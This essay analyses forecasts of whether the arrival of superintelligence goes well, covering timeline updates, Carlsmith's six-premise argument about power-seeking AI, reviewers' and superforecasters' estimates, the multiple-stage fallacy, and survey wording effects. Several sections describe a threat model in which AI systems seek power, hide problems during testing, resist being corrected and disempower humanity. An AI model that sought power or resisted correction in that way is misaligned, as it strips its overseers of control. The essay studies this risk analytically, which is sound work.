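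After 74 years, in 2100, the unsettled share is e^(−2.59), or about 7.5%. Applying the rates once a year instead of continuously would leave 7.2%. By then there is a 52.9% chance that the world has settled well, a 26.4% chance of catastrophe and a 13.2% chance of a stable bad state. By 2300 the unsettled share is below 0.01%, so the deadline in question 4118 would hardly affect the answer. If the same question had a deadline of 2100, the answer would be four percentage points lower.

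Changing the rates shows which assumptions matter most.

| Rates per year | Good, eventually | Catastrophe, eventually | Stable bad state, eventually | Unsettled in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 1%, 0.5% | 57% | 29% | 14% | 7.5% |
| Catastrophe halved to 0.5% | 67% | 17% | 17% | 10.9% |
| Catastrophe doubled to 2% | 44% | 44% | 11% | 3.6% |
| Good state doubled to 4% | 73% | 18% | 9% | 1.7% |
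| All three doubled | 57% | 29% | 14% | 0.6% |

Halving the risk of catastrophe raises the chance of a stable bad state from 14% to 17%, because some of the worlds that avoid extinction end up under a permanent tyranny. Doubling the rates of all three outcomes makes them happen sooner but leaves the probability of each unchanged. Speeding up events improves the odds of the good outcome only if its rate rises proportionally more than the combined rate of the bad ones.

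A forecaster who is unsure of a rate should work out the chance of a good state for each possible value of the rate and then average the results. If the catastrophe rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, its average is 1%, but the eventual chance of a good state is 77% at the lower rate and 45% at the higher one. Those chances average 61%, whereas using the average rate of 1% gives 57%.

The model's weakest assumption is that the rates stay constant. It implies that a world still unsettled in 2076 has the same prospects as the world of 2026, whatever people have built or learned in between. But a stable good state with superintelligence is impossible until superintelligence exists, and during the transition all three rates could rise to tens of percentage points per year. The chance of a good outcome depends on when each rate peaks. If the world has ten years with a 3% yearly risk of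 catastrophe and no chance of a good state, then follows the original rates, the eventual chance of a good outcome drops from 57% to 42%.

### How soon forecasters expect it

Some forecasters now think the period of rapid change is about to begin. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, a company would then rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

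The main reason for the update was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical pace, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

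Their methods give dates for the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use figures about the same company. Outsiders also can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic had most of the material METR found most informative removed from the published assessment, and METR says that much of the removed material had more than one plausible interpretation.

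These forecasts have also moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Mowshowitz thinks the latest change is in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

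Because the question stays open until 2300, expecting superintelligence in 2027 instead of 2040 adds little to the probability that it arrives, which was already high for most of these forecasters. The earlier date matters more for the conditional forecast. Lifland and colleagues say that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. A person who accepted both claims could become more confident that superintelligence is coming and less confident in a positive transition.

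### The case that institutions will set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the slowness with which people and organizations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. For example, AI might find new drugs very fast, but clinical trials take years. They want to know whether regulators could make testing faster, and they criticize both those who assume that superintelligence will remove such obstacles and those who treat the obstacles as permanent.

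They also doubt that current tests show how close AI is to improving itself. Most of these tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has progressed rapidly on such tasks. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Their test used public models, whereas METR examined a company's internal work, so both findings could be accurate. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve.

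If Kapoor and colleagues are right about institutions, the yearly rates depend on more than AI's abilities. Slow institutions would lower the eventual odds of a good outcome only if they delayed good outcomes more than bad ones. They might, because a good, stable world needs working courts, hospitals and governments, while a catastrophe might need only one dangerous system in a laboratory. In the model, halving the rate of the good state from 2% to 1%, with the other rates unchanged, cuts its eventual share from 57% to 40%. Kapoor and colleagues propose making society resilient, so that it can withstand attacks and accidents even when highly capable AI is widely available. That would lower the rate of catastrophe whether superintelligence came in 2027 or 2057.

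Slow adoption also gives people time to correct mistakes. Alexander gives even odds that AI able to do 90% of knowledge work will be doing half of it within ten years, but also even odds that AI will surpass the top human geniuses within four. If both medians are right, superintelligence would arrive while most offices were still adapting to earlier AI. The delay would therefore protect society less from a superintelligence than from disruption by ordinary AI.

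### Whether faster arrival helps

If radically smarter-than-human AI arrives sooner, there is less time for some other catastrophe to come first, but also less time to make the AI safe. Whether earlier arrival raises the probability of reaching a stable, positive world depends on which effect is larger.

Alexander estimates that a 30-year pause in AI would carry a 5% risk of humanity destroying itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. Together these come to about 14%, or 0.5% per year. Suppose that superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year and that the transition has a 60% chance of going well. The probability that superintelligence arrives before a catastrophe is then 5/5.5, or 91%, and the overall chance of a good outcome is 54.5%. Doubling the arrival rate raises these figures to 95% and 57.1%. But if faster arrival also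 lowers the chance of the transition going well from 60% to below 57.3%, the overall chance falls below the original 54.5%.

Those three points are a small margin. Alexander thinks p(doom) is 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that has years to work than with a mediocre one that its company rushes. In this example, even instant arrival could raise the chance of arriving safely by only nine points, so speed would help only if extra time added very little safety or the background risk were much higher than 0.5% per year. The background risk could well rise. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects new technologies other than AI to increase it, and argues that an aligned superintelligence could help humanity manage such dangers.

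The rate of safety progress determines how long it is worth waiting. For example, a transition might carry a 20% risk of catastrophe today, with a background risk of 0.5% per year.

| Years of delay | Chance of success if the transition risk shrinks by a tenth each year | Chance of success if it shrinks by a hundredth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 88% | 78% |
| 30 | 85% | 73% |
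| 50 | 78% | 68% |

The best delay is about 14 years if safety progress is fast, but if progress is slow, every year of waiting makes success less likely. Binder (2021), whose model Bostrom summarizes, gives the general rule that the best time to stop waiting is when the chance of a safe transition is growing at the same proportional rate as the background risk is reducing it.

Bostrom's own analysis favours shorter delays, usually a few years at most, because its goal is to increase the life expectancy of people now alive. Deaths from old age therefore count against waiting. With Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years of life for the average person, the 14-year delay shrinks to less than one year. In Bostrom's simplest calculation, which compares launching now with never launching, people could accept a risk of universal death of up to 97% and still expect to live longer. A policy could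 thus raise the average person's life expectancy but lower the chance of a positive transition. Bostrom leaves analysis from the standpoint of future generations for later work.

A delay can also change a forecast without making anyone safer. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause in time, but does not cut p(doom) from 20% to 12% on that basis, partly because a pause may only postpone the danger. On a question that closes in 2050, a pause until 2060 would lower both the chance of an AI catastrophe and the chance of a positive transition. On a question that closes in 2300, the same pause would affect the forecast only through what people achieved during it.

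## Estimates built from a chain of steps, and the objections to them

Splitting a forecast into arrival and outcome still leaves a broad question about what superintelligence will do to the world. Many forecasters break that question into a chain of conditional claims and multiply the probabilities, as with the Ragnarök questions. The claims don't have to be independent, but the forecaster has to estimate each later probability assuming the earlier claims are true. A world where they are true may be very different from the one the forecaster expects.

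### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, built the best-known chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). The paper covers AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

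Power is useful for almost any goal, so a capable planner whose goals are slightly wrong would have a reason to seek it and to resist people who tried to take it back. Carlsmith turns this worry into six premises about what happens by 2070.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
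| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

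Carlsmith has some doubts about the second premise because collections of specialized tools, none of which plans strategically, might be able to do most of the work people want from AI. He gives the third premise only 40% because a system with imperfect goals only has to behave acceptably in the situations it meets, and training hard against power-seeking might achieve that. Tests before deployment should also reveal many problems, unless the system manages to hide them.

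If the third premise is true, though, developers are likely to be building dangerous systems that look useful, and Carlsmith expects the less careful developers to deploy them. He gives the fourth premise 65% rather than more because smaller accidents would probably come first and prompt some response. A trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of ending human control. After failures that large, governments might ban whole classes of systems, much as some countries cut back on nuclear power after nuclear accidents. Rapid progress in AI would give governments less time to react.

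The sixth premise covers only disempowerment that people did not choose. Carlsmith leaves open whether humanity should eventually share power with AI.

When he tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. The product leaves out some ways of reaching the same outcome, such as someone deploying a system by accident, so he would add a percentage point or two. The estimate excludes disasters in which people misuse AI that works as intended.

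In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note on the change gives no new figures for the separate premises, but a large revision to just one of them could explain the increase. For example, raising the fifth from 40% to 80% brings the product to 10.3%.

AI's progress since 2021 has affected the first premise most. A forecaster who now considers it certain and leaves the other five probabilities unchanged gets 7.9%. But those probabilities should probably change too, because if powerful systems arrive decades before 2070, researchers will have had less time to learn how to make them safe.

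### What reviewers and superforecasters answered

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for a rough probability for each premise, since even a rough number is more informative than a word like "plausible". Twelve reviewers gave overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. The table shows five of these reviewers, with Carlsmith and a group of superforecasters for comparison. The product is the six answers multiplied together, and the last column is the overall probability each person or group gave.

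| Forecaster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Joe Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
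| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

Kokotajlo expected powerful AI by about 2030 and doubted that civilization would get useful warnings or respond well to them. Aschenbrenner expected it much later. He thought people could correct most failures, since many AIs and companies would be competing and other AI systems could help. He also thought AIs that escaped correction might have only subtly wrong values, or even better values than ours. Garfinkel thought developers might find it fairly easy to select for systems that don't seek power.

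Thorstad wanted a better argument that AIs would seek power at all. His 0.1% for the third premise and 0.5% for the fifth account for most of the gap between his estimate and everyone else's. If he had given Carlsmith's figures for those two premises, the product of his estimates would have been 0.7%. He also doubts that existential risk will soon fall to a very low level.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment answered the same questions separately. Their median overall estimate was 0.3%. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and by May 2023 the median was 1%.

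They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument and much less worried about the second. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice his 21%, but their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought humanity was quite likely to face a serious problem with power-seeking AI and very likely to contain it. Carlsmith pointed out that their 40% for the sixth premise is partly a judgement about ethics, but this explains little of the difference, because replacing it with his 95% would raise the product of all six premises to only 0.5%.

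The same group's answers to a separate question imply a higher risk. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their answer for Carlsmith's argument. The later deadline explains some of the difference, and the separate question also covers any loss of control, not only the route through his six premises.

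Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only slightly in response. The superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on short-range questions as a guide to an event decades away.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several reviewers thought the argument's structure had lowered its estimate. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* illustrates this problem using an estimate by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. Trump got through the first four. By Silver's figures, he then had a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%, and he won.

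One surprising result can't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen. Yudkowsky objects to the reasoning behind the estimate, where he sees three possible errors.

**Weak conditioning.** People estimate a late stage from what they believe now, without imagining how much their beliefs would have changed if every earlier stage had already happened. Suppose a forecaster thinks that society is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI. In a careless society, each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and in a careful one each has a 10% chance. Each step has a 50% chance when considered alone, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6%. The true probability is

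0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 26.6%.

If the first step happens, that is strong evidence that society is careless, so the second step's conditional probability is 82%, the third's is 89%, and the others are about 90%. A forecaster who knew about the problem but moved only halfway from 50% to these figures would still get about 8% for the whole chain.

**Missing routes.** A chain gives the probability that every listed step happens, but the outcome might happen without some of them. Lifland put Carlsmith's scenario at 30% but any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%.

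People tend to give each step a moderate probability because they are reluctant to go as high as 95%, especially if they have read about overconfidence. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that the markets' figure for Trump's last two stages implied something like 80% for one and 90% for the other, which would have sounded reckless without a market to support it. If every step gets a moderate number, anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by adding steps.

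Small errors at each step compound quickly. If a forecaster sets every step's probability at nine tenths of its correct value, a three-step chain gives 73% of the right answer, a six-step chain 53%, and a twenty-step chain 12%. Shifting all of Carlsmith's original figures by a few percentage points has a similar effect.

| Change to each of the six premises | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
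| 10 points lower | 1.6% |
| 5 points lower | 3.0% |
| No change | 5.1% |
| 5 points higher | 8.4% |
| 10 points higher (the sixth stops at 100%) | 12.7% |

Few people could say whether to give one of these premises a probability of 40% or 50%, yet the results in the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of eight.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He noted that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ for a chain of *n* steps, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected this habit. His own probabilities for a three-step version of the argument were 85%, 95% and 95%, or 77% overall. When he quickly did the six-step version, he got 69%, and he took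 the drop as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy either.

### Replies to the charge

Breaking a question into parts is a standard forecasting method. The Good Judgment Project, a research team, won a US government forecasting tournament, and someone who had made predictions for it recalled that its top forecasters did this all the time. The remark is quoted in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. One commenter objected that the name makes it too easy to dismiss any many-step estimate without finding an error in it.

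That objection was partly about Yudkowsky's treatment of Jeff Kaufman, who had estimated the odds that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Yudkowsky called the estimate an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), which describes the fallacy as a way to get predictive modelling wrong. Some readers thought Kaufman had not made the errors, but one gave a good reason to suspect that he had not adjusted the odds of later steps enough for the success of earlier ones. His figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, cryonics would probably have become large and successful, making most of the later steps more likely to succeed.

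Some outcomes do need many things to happen. Carlsmith's example is a person who wins the lottery and shortly afterwards is struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a more realistic case, in which AI forecasting agents gave a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. New treatments would have to work against more than 200 viruses, pass their trials, win approval and reach most of the population. An estimate that ignored these steps would probably be too high.

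Carlsmith argues that a single overall guess can hide steps, just as a long chain can exaggerate them. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he already knew the longer version's answer and tried to keep the two consistent. His reply to the objection about independence is better. How hard alignment is and how soon powerful AI arrives seem to be largely separate facts, so learning one needn't tell us much about the other. But he found it plausible that the fourth and fifth premises were more closely linked than his numbers allowed, since an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to do much more.

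Another commenter worried more about overconfidence than underconfidence. Both can happen in the same estimate. Six cautious answers of 50% multiply to 1.6%, which is a very confident forecast that the event won't happen.

The fallacy is therefore a reason to check an estimate, but doesn't by itself show that the estimate is too low. To show that, a critic has to identify a step whose conditional probability should be higher or a route to the outcome that the chain omits. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises are good candidates for steps with probabilities that are too low. He thinks the omitted routes add little, because nearly every story about power-seeking AI involves strong incentives and a hard alignment problem.

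### Chains that end in survival

Carlsmith also restated his argument in positive terms. Humanity avoids the catastrophe if APS systems don't become possible, if safe ones aren't much harder to build, or if dangerous ones don't disempower everyone. This gives about a 95% chance of avoiding it. Soares objected that the restatement keeps the same bias, because any one of these conditions is enough for survival. If each of six steps has a 50% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 64.

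Soares wanted a chain in which survival requires several things to go right. As an illustration, he supposed that humanity would survive only if it had at least 20 years to prepare (a 50% chance), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three, and the overall estimate depends heavily on how likely that is. Suppose survival is certain when all three hold and has a 30% chance otherwise. The overall chance is then 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or 46%, about twice the 22.5% chance that all three hold.

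Soares, writing as So8res (2022) in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, later put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%, because he thinks survival requires several things to go right and a failure in any of them could lead to ruin. In his view, at least one leading organization needs a workable plan for using AI to prevent others from destroying the world, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to notice every fatal technical problem early enough to solve it. The organization must also be able to tell a real solution from a false one under great pressure and keep its technology from leaking.

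When many groups develop powerful AI, a single failure can be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 20 developers each have an independent 3% chance of releasing a fatal system, the chance that at least one does is 46%. Lifland similarly argued that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether some particular group of AIs will overpower humanity, when readers should ask whether humanity can reach a state in which nobody ever deploys AIs that could.

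Soares recognized that his own list could lead to the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy, making survival look too unlikely. The steps are correlated, since a civilization able to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. Adding more problems also can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He is pessimistic mainly because he thinks humanity handles such problems badly, and he cites the American response to COVID-19 as an example.

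His critics found omissions as well. One pointed out that he assumes, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Another said he leaves out the possibilities that AI's abilities improve slowly and that a serious warning prompts a huge effort to avert disaster. Each of these could let humanity survive after failing some step on his list.

Adding up ways to fail can overstate the risk if the failures are correlated. Ten independent ways to fail, each with a 15% chance, give about an 80% chance that at least one happens. But if the same badly run worlds fail in all ten ways and other worlds fail in none, the chance is only 15%.

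### The same habits in both directions

A chain that estimates the chance of a positive transition must cover more than survival. The one below uses the Metaculus question's deadline of 2300 and takes Carlsmith's six percentages in a different order.

| Step towards a positive transition | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence arrives and no existential catastrophe comes first | 80% | 80% |
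| 2. Researchers have learned how to make it pursue the goals people intend | 65% | 52% |
| 3. Every developer able to build it uses that knowledge, despite competition | 40% | 21% |
| 4. No person or group uses it to take permanent control | 65% | 14% |
| 5. People keep real influence after AI does most of the work | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Life in the resulting world is better than life today | 95% | 5.1% |

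None of these numbers looks extreme. Someone who accepted them, and kept Carlsmith's figures after extending his deadline to 2300, would give a 5% chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI and a 5% chance of a positive transition. Readers would think this person was an optimist if they saw only the first chain, and a pessimist if they saw only the second.

The two answers are compatible, but they leave 90% for everything else. The imaginary forecaster who answered 50% to the Metaculus question gave other catastrophes, a permanent human dictatorship, a world still unsettled in 2300 and no superintelligence at all a combined 30%. That leaves about 60 percentage points unaccounted for. Either these other outcomes are far more likely than that forecaster thought, or at least one of the chains produces an estimate that is much too low.

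The second chain's probabilities for the third and fifth steps are probably too low. One careless developer might do little harm if well-behaved AIs are strong enough to stop its system. A forecaster like Ben, who counts a world where people are comfortable but not in control as positive, would not require the fifth step.

### How to build a sounder breakdown

A better method is to list outcomes that don't overlap and together cover every possibility, then consider how each branch could lead to each one. Working backwards from an outcome can reveal missing branches. For example, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) starts from a hypothetical failed transition to AGI and looks for scenarios that could have led to it.

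Factors that affect several later steps belong near the start of the breakdown. In the example of the careless and careful societies, asking first which kind of society exists removes the hidden correlation, because the steps are independent within each society. Carlsmith similarly suggests that if Trump's skill as a campaigner affects his chances at every stage, it should be a separate premise, with a branch for the case where he wins without it.

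The numbers in the next example are invented. Superintelligence has an 85% chance of arriving by 2300 and before any existential catastrophe. If it does, alignment has a 60% chance of working.

| Outcome by 2300 | If alignment works | If alignment fails | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable good state | 75% | 30% | 48% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | 5% | 50% | 20% |
| Stable bad state under human rulers | 15% | 10% | 11% |
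| No stable state yet | 5% | 10% | 6% |
| Superintelligence does not arrive first | – | – | 15% |

The overall chance of a good state is 0.85 × (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 48%. Treating working alignment as necessary would give only 38%, because it would leave out the worlds where people noticed a failure in time and corrected it. Treating failed alignment as necessary for catastrophe would give 17% instead of 20%. The last column adds up to 100%, so a forecaster who raises the probability of one outcome must lower that of another.

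Each step in the chain needs its conditions written out in full. One superforecaster gave 7%, 5% and 6% for Carlsmith's last three premises and 5% for the whole argument, although the six answers multiply to about 0.007%. The forecaster seems to have given the last three as overall probabilities, not as probabilities conditional on the earlier premises.

A direct estimate can expose errors like this, especially if the forecaster writes it down before multiplying anything. The probabilities Kokotajlo gave his premises multiply to 44%, but he put the whole argument at 65%. His estimates for the steps may have been too cautious, as he suspected, or his overall figure may have included other routes to catastrophe. The direct estimate isn't necessarily better, since it could come from habit or from friends. Carlsmith, for instance, worried that the people he talked to most about AI risk were heavily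 selected for being concerned about it.

The check has to compare each person's steps with that person's own overall estimate, because a product of medians may not match anyone's view. When the 21 superforecasters worked alone, the product of their median answers was 0.9%, three times the median of their overall estimates. After the discussions, the product was only a fifth of the overall median.

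## How wording changes the answers

A person's forecast can change with the wording of a question even if their view of the future stays the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of this for AI, a survey of researchers by AI Impacts. In October 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, took part. For several topics, the team wrote more than one version of a question and randomly assigned people to see one of them. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference must come from the questions.

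### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Almost everyone answered the first question. Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point and divided 100 percentage points among five kinds of long-run effect on humanity. The options ranged from "extremely good", such as a future in which people flourish more and more, to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. Between them were a mildly good option, a neutral one and a mildly bad one. The median was 10% for extremely good outcomes and 5% for extremely bad ones. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

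Each respondent also answered one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect of HLMI (one of five options) | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
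| Extinction or disempowerment caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways that AI advances could cause extinction, so the third row should not have a higher probability than the second. Yet its median is 10%, twice the second row's 5%. The medians exaggerate the difference between the groups, because most people answer in round numbers and a small shift in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The share of people giving at least 10% was only four points higher for the third row, which chance could produce in groups of this size.

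The gap between the first two rows is harder to explain. "Extremely bad" seems to cover everything in the second row and perhaps other outcomes too, and respondents to the first question assumed HLMI would arrive. Both differences should have made the first answer higher. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives a mean of 9% on the five-point scale and 16.2% on the extinction question. One possible reason is that respondents had to divide 100 points among five outcomes on the scale, three of them neutral or good, while the extinction question asked for a single number.

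Katja Grace, who leads the survey, emphasizes how close the four medians are. In *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (Grace, 2025), she reports that the median was 5% among people who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. So people who were already worried about AI can't be the reason the overall median is at least 5%. She accepts that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, since some respondents wrote in other disasters.

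AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In a July 2025 reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace wrote that the results should be out soon, and in October 2025 they were still "coming soon". They are not in the list of posts on AI Impacts' blog, so the 2023 answers, now three years old, are the latest available.

### Every task or every occupation

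Wording had a much larger effect on dates. One group of 1,714 respondents forecast when HLMI, which covers every task, would be feasible. Another group of 774 forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
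| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The forecast date for automating every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, but it has been at least 69 years later in all three surveys.

An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), offers several possible explanations. Only respondents who forecast tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who forecast occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about the hardest cases may have pushed their final answer later. The word "occupation" may also have made them more likely to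 picture physical work, or they may have given the date when employers would replace people, although they were told to ignore adoption.

Nobody has tested these explanations separately. The instruction about disruption seems too weak to account for 69 years, unless many respondents expected science to nearly collapse. The list of jobs is a more plausible cause, and AI Impacts could test it by leaving the list out for half the respondents.

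The survey also asked for a date in two ways. Some respondents gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% point was 34 years away (2057) for the first group and 17 years away (2040) for the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get the 2047 figure.

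These differences could affect a forecast of a positive transition by 2100. Suppose someone uses the survey to estimate when superintelligence will arrive and thinks that, if it arrives, the outcome has a 60% chance of being good. With the survey's date for tasks, the chance of arrival by 2100 is above 50%, so the chance of a positive transition is above 30%. With the date for occupations, both chances are below those levels. The choice matters less for question 4118, which closes in 2300, long after both dates.

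### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, found a far larger effect in a survey of the public. The respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to a summary by Bridget Williams and the institute. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million.

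Since 5% is 1 in 20, the second answer is 750,000 times lower than the first. The result comes from the tournament's full report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023). An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute recalled that the size of the effect had surprised the whole team, in the discussion under the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

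The two groups saw different formats and different examples, and either difference could have caused the gap. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a 5% chance as less risky than a chance of 1 in 20. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore write 5% but never 1 in 20. The examples also gave people something to compare extinction with. Anyone who thought extinction was much less likely than death by lightning had to choose an X well above 300,000, and the median respondent chose 50 times that number.

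A commenter on the announcement suggested a way to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the answer format. One group would see examples of rare events, such as a newborn becoming US president, and answer in percentages. The other would see examples of common events, such as a die landing on five, and answer in the form "1 in X". If the percentage group gave lower answers, the examples would matter more than the format.

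Neither median is a good estimate of the risk. 1 in 15 million is more than a thousand times lower than Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for natural risks alone, even though it should also include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. The 5% is no better supported. Most respondents had probably never thought of a number before, and a feeling that something is very unlikely can fit numbers that differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

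The result is weaker evidence about experts, because the experiment was on the general public. The institute's employee expected a smaller effect in the tournament itself, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that even if the format lowered superforecasters' answers by a factor of a thousand instead of nearly a million, it would still completely change how people interpret their forecasts. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100, which is some evidence for the employee's view, because it shows that answering in percentages had not confined them to whole numbers.

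Grace defends the AI researchers in a similar way in her FAQ. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers answered 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers were confused attempts to express a tiny number. People who had thought a lot about the subject and had probably seen other very small probabilities gave similar or somewhat higher answers.

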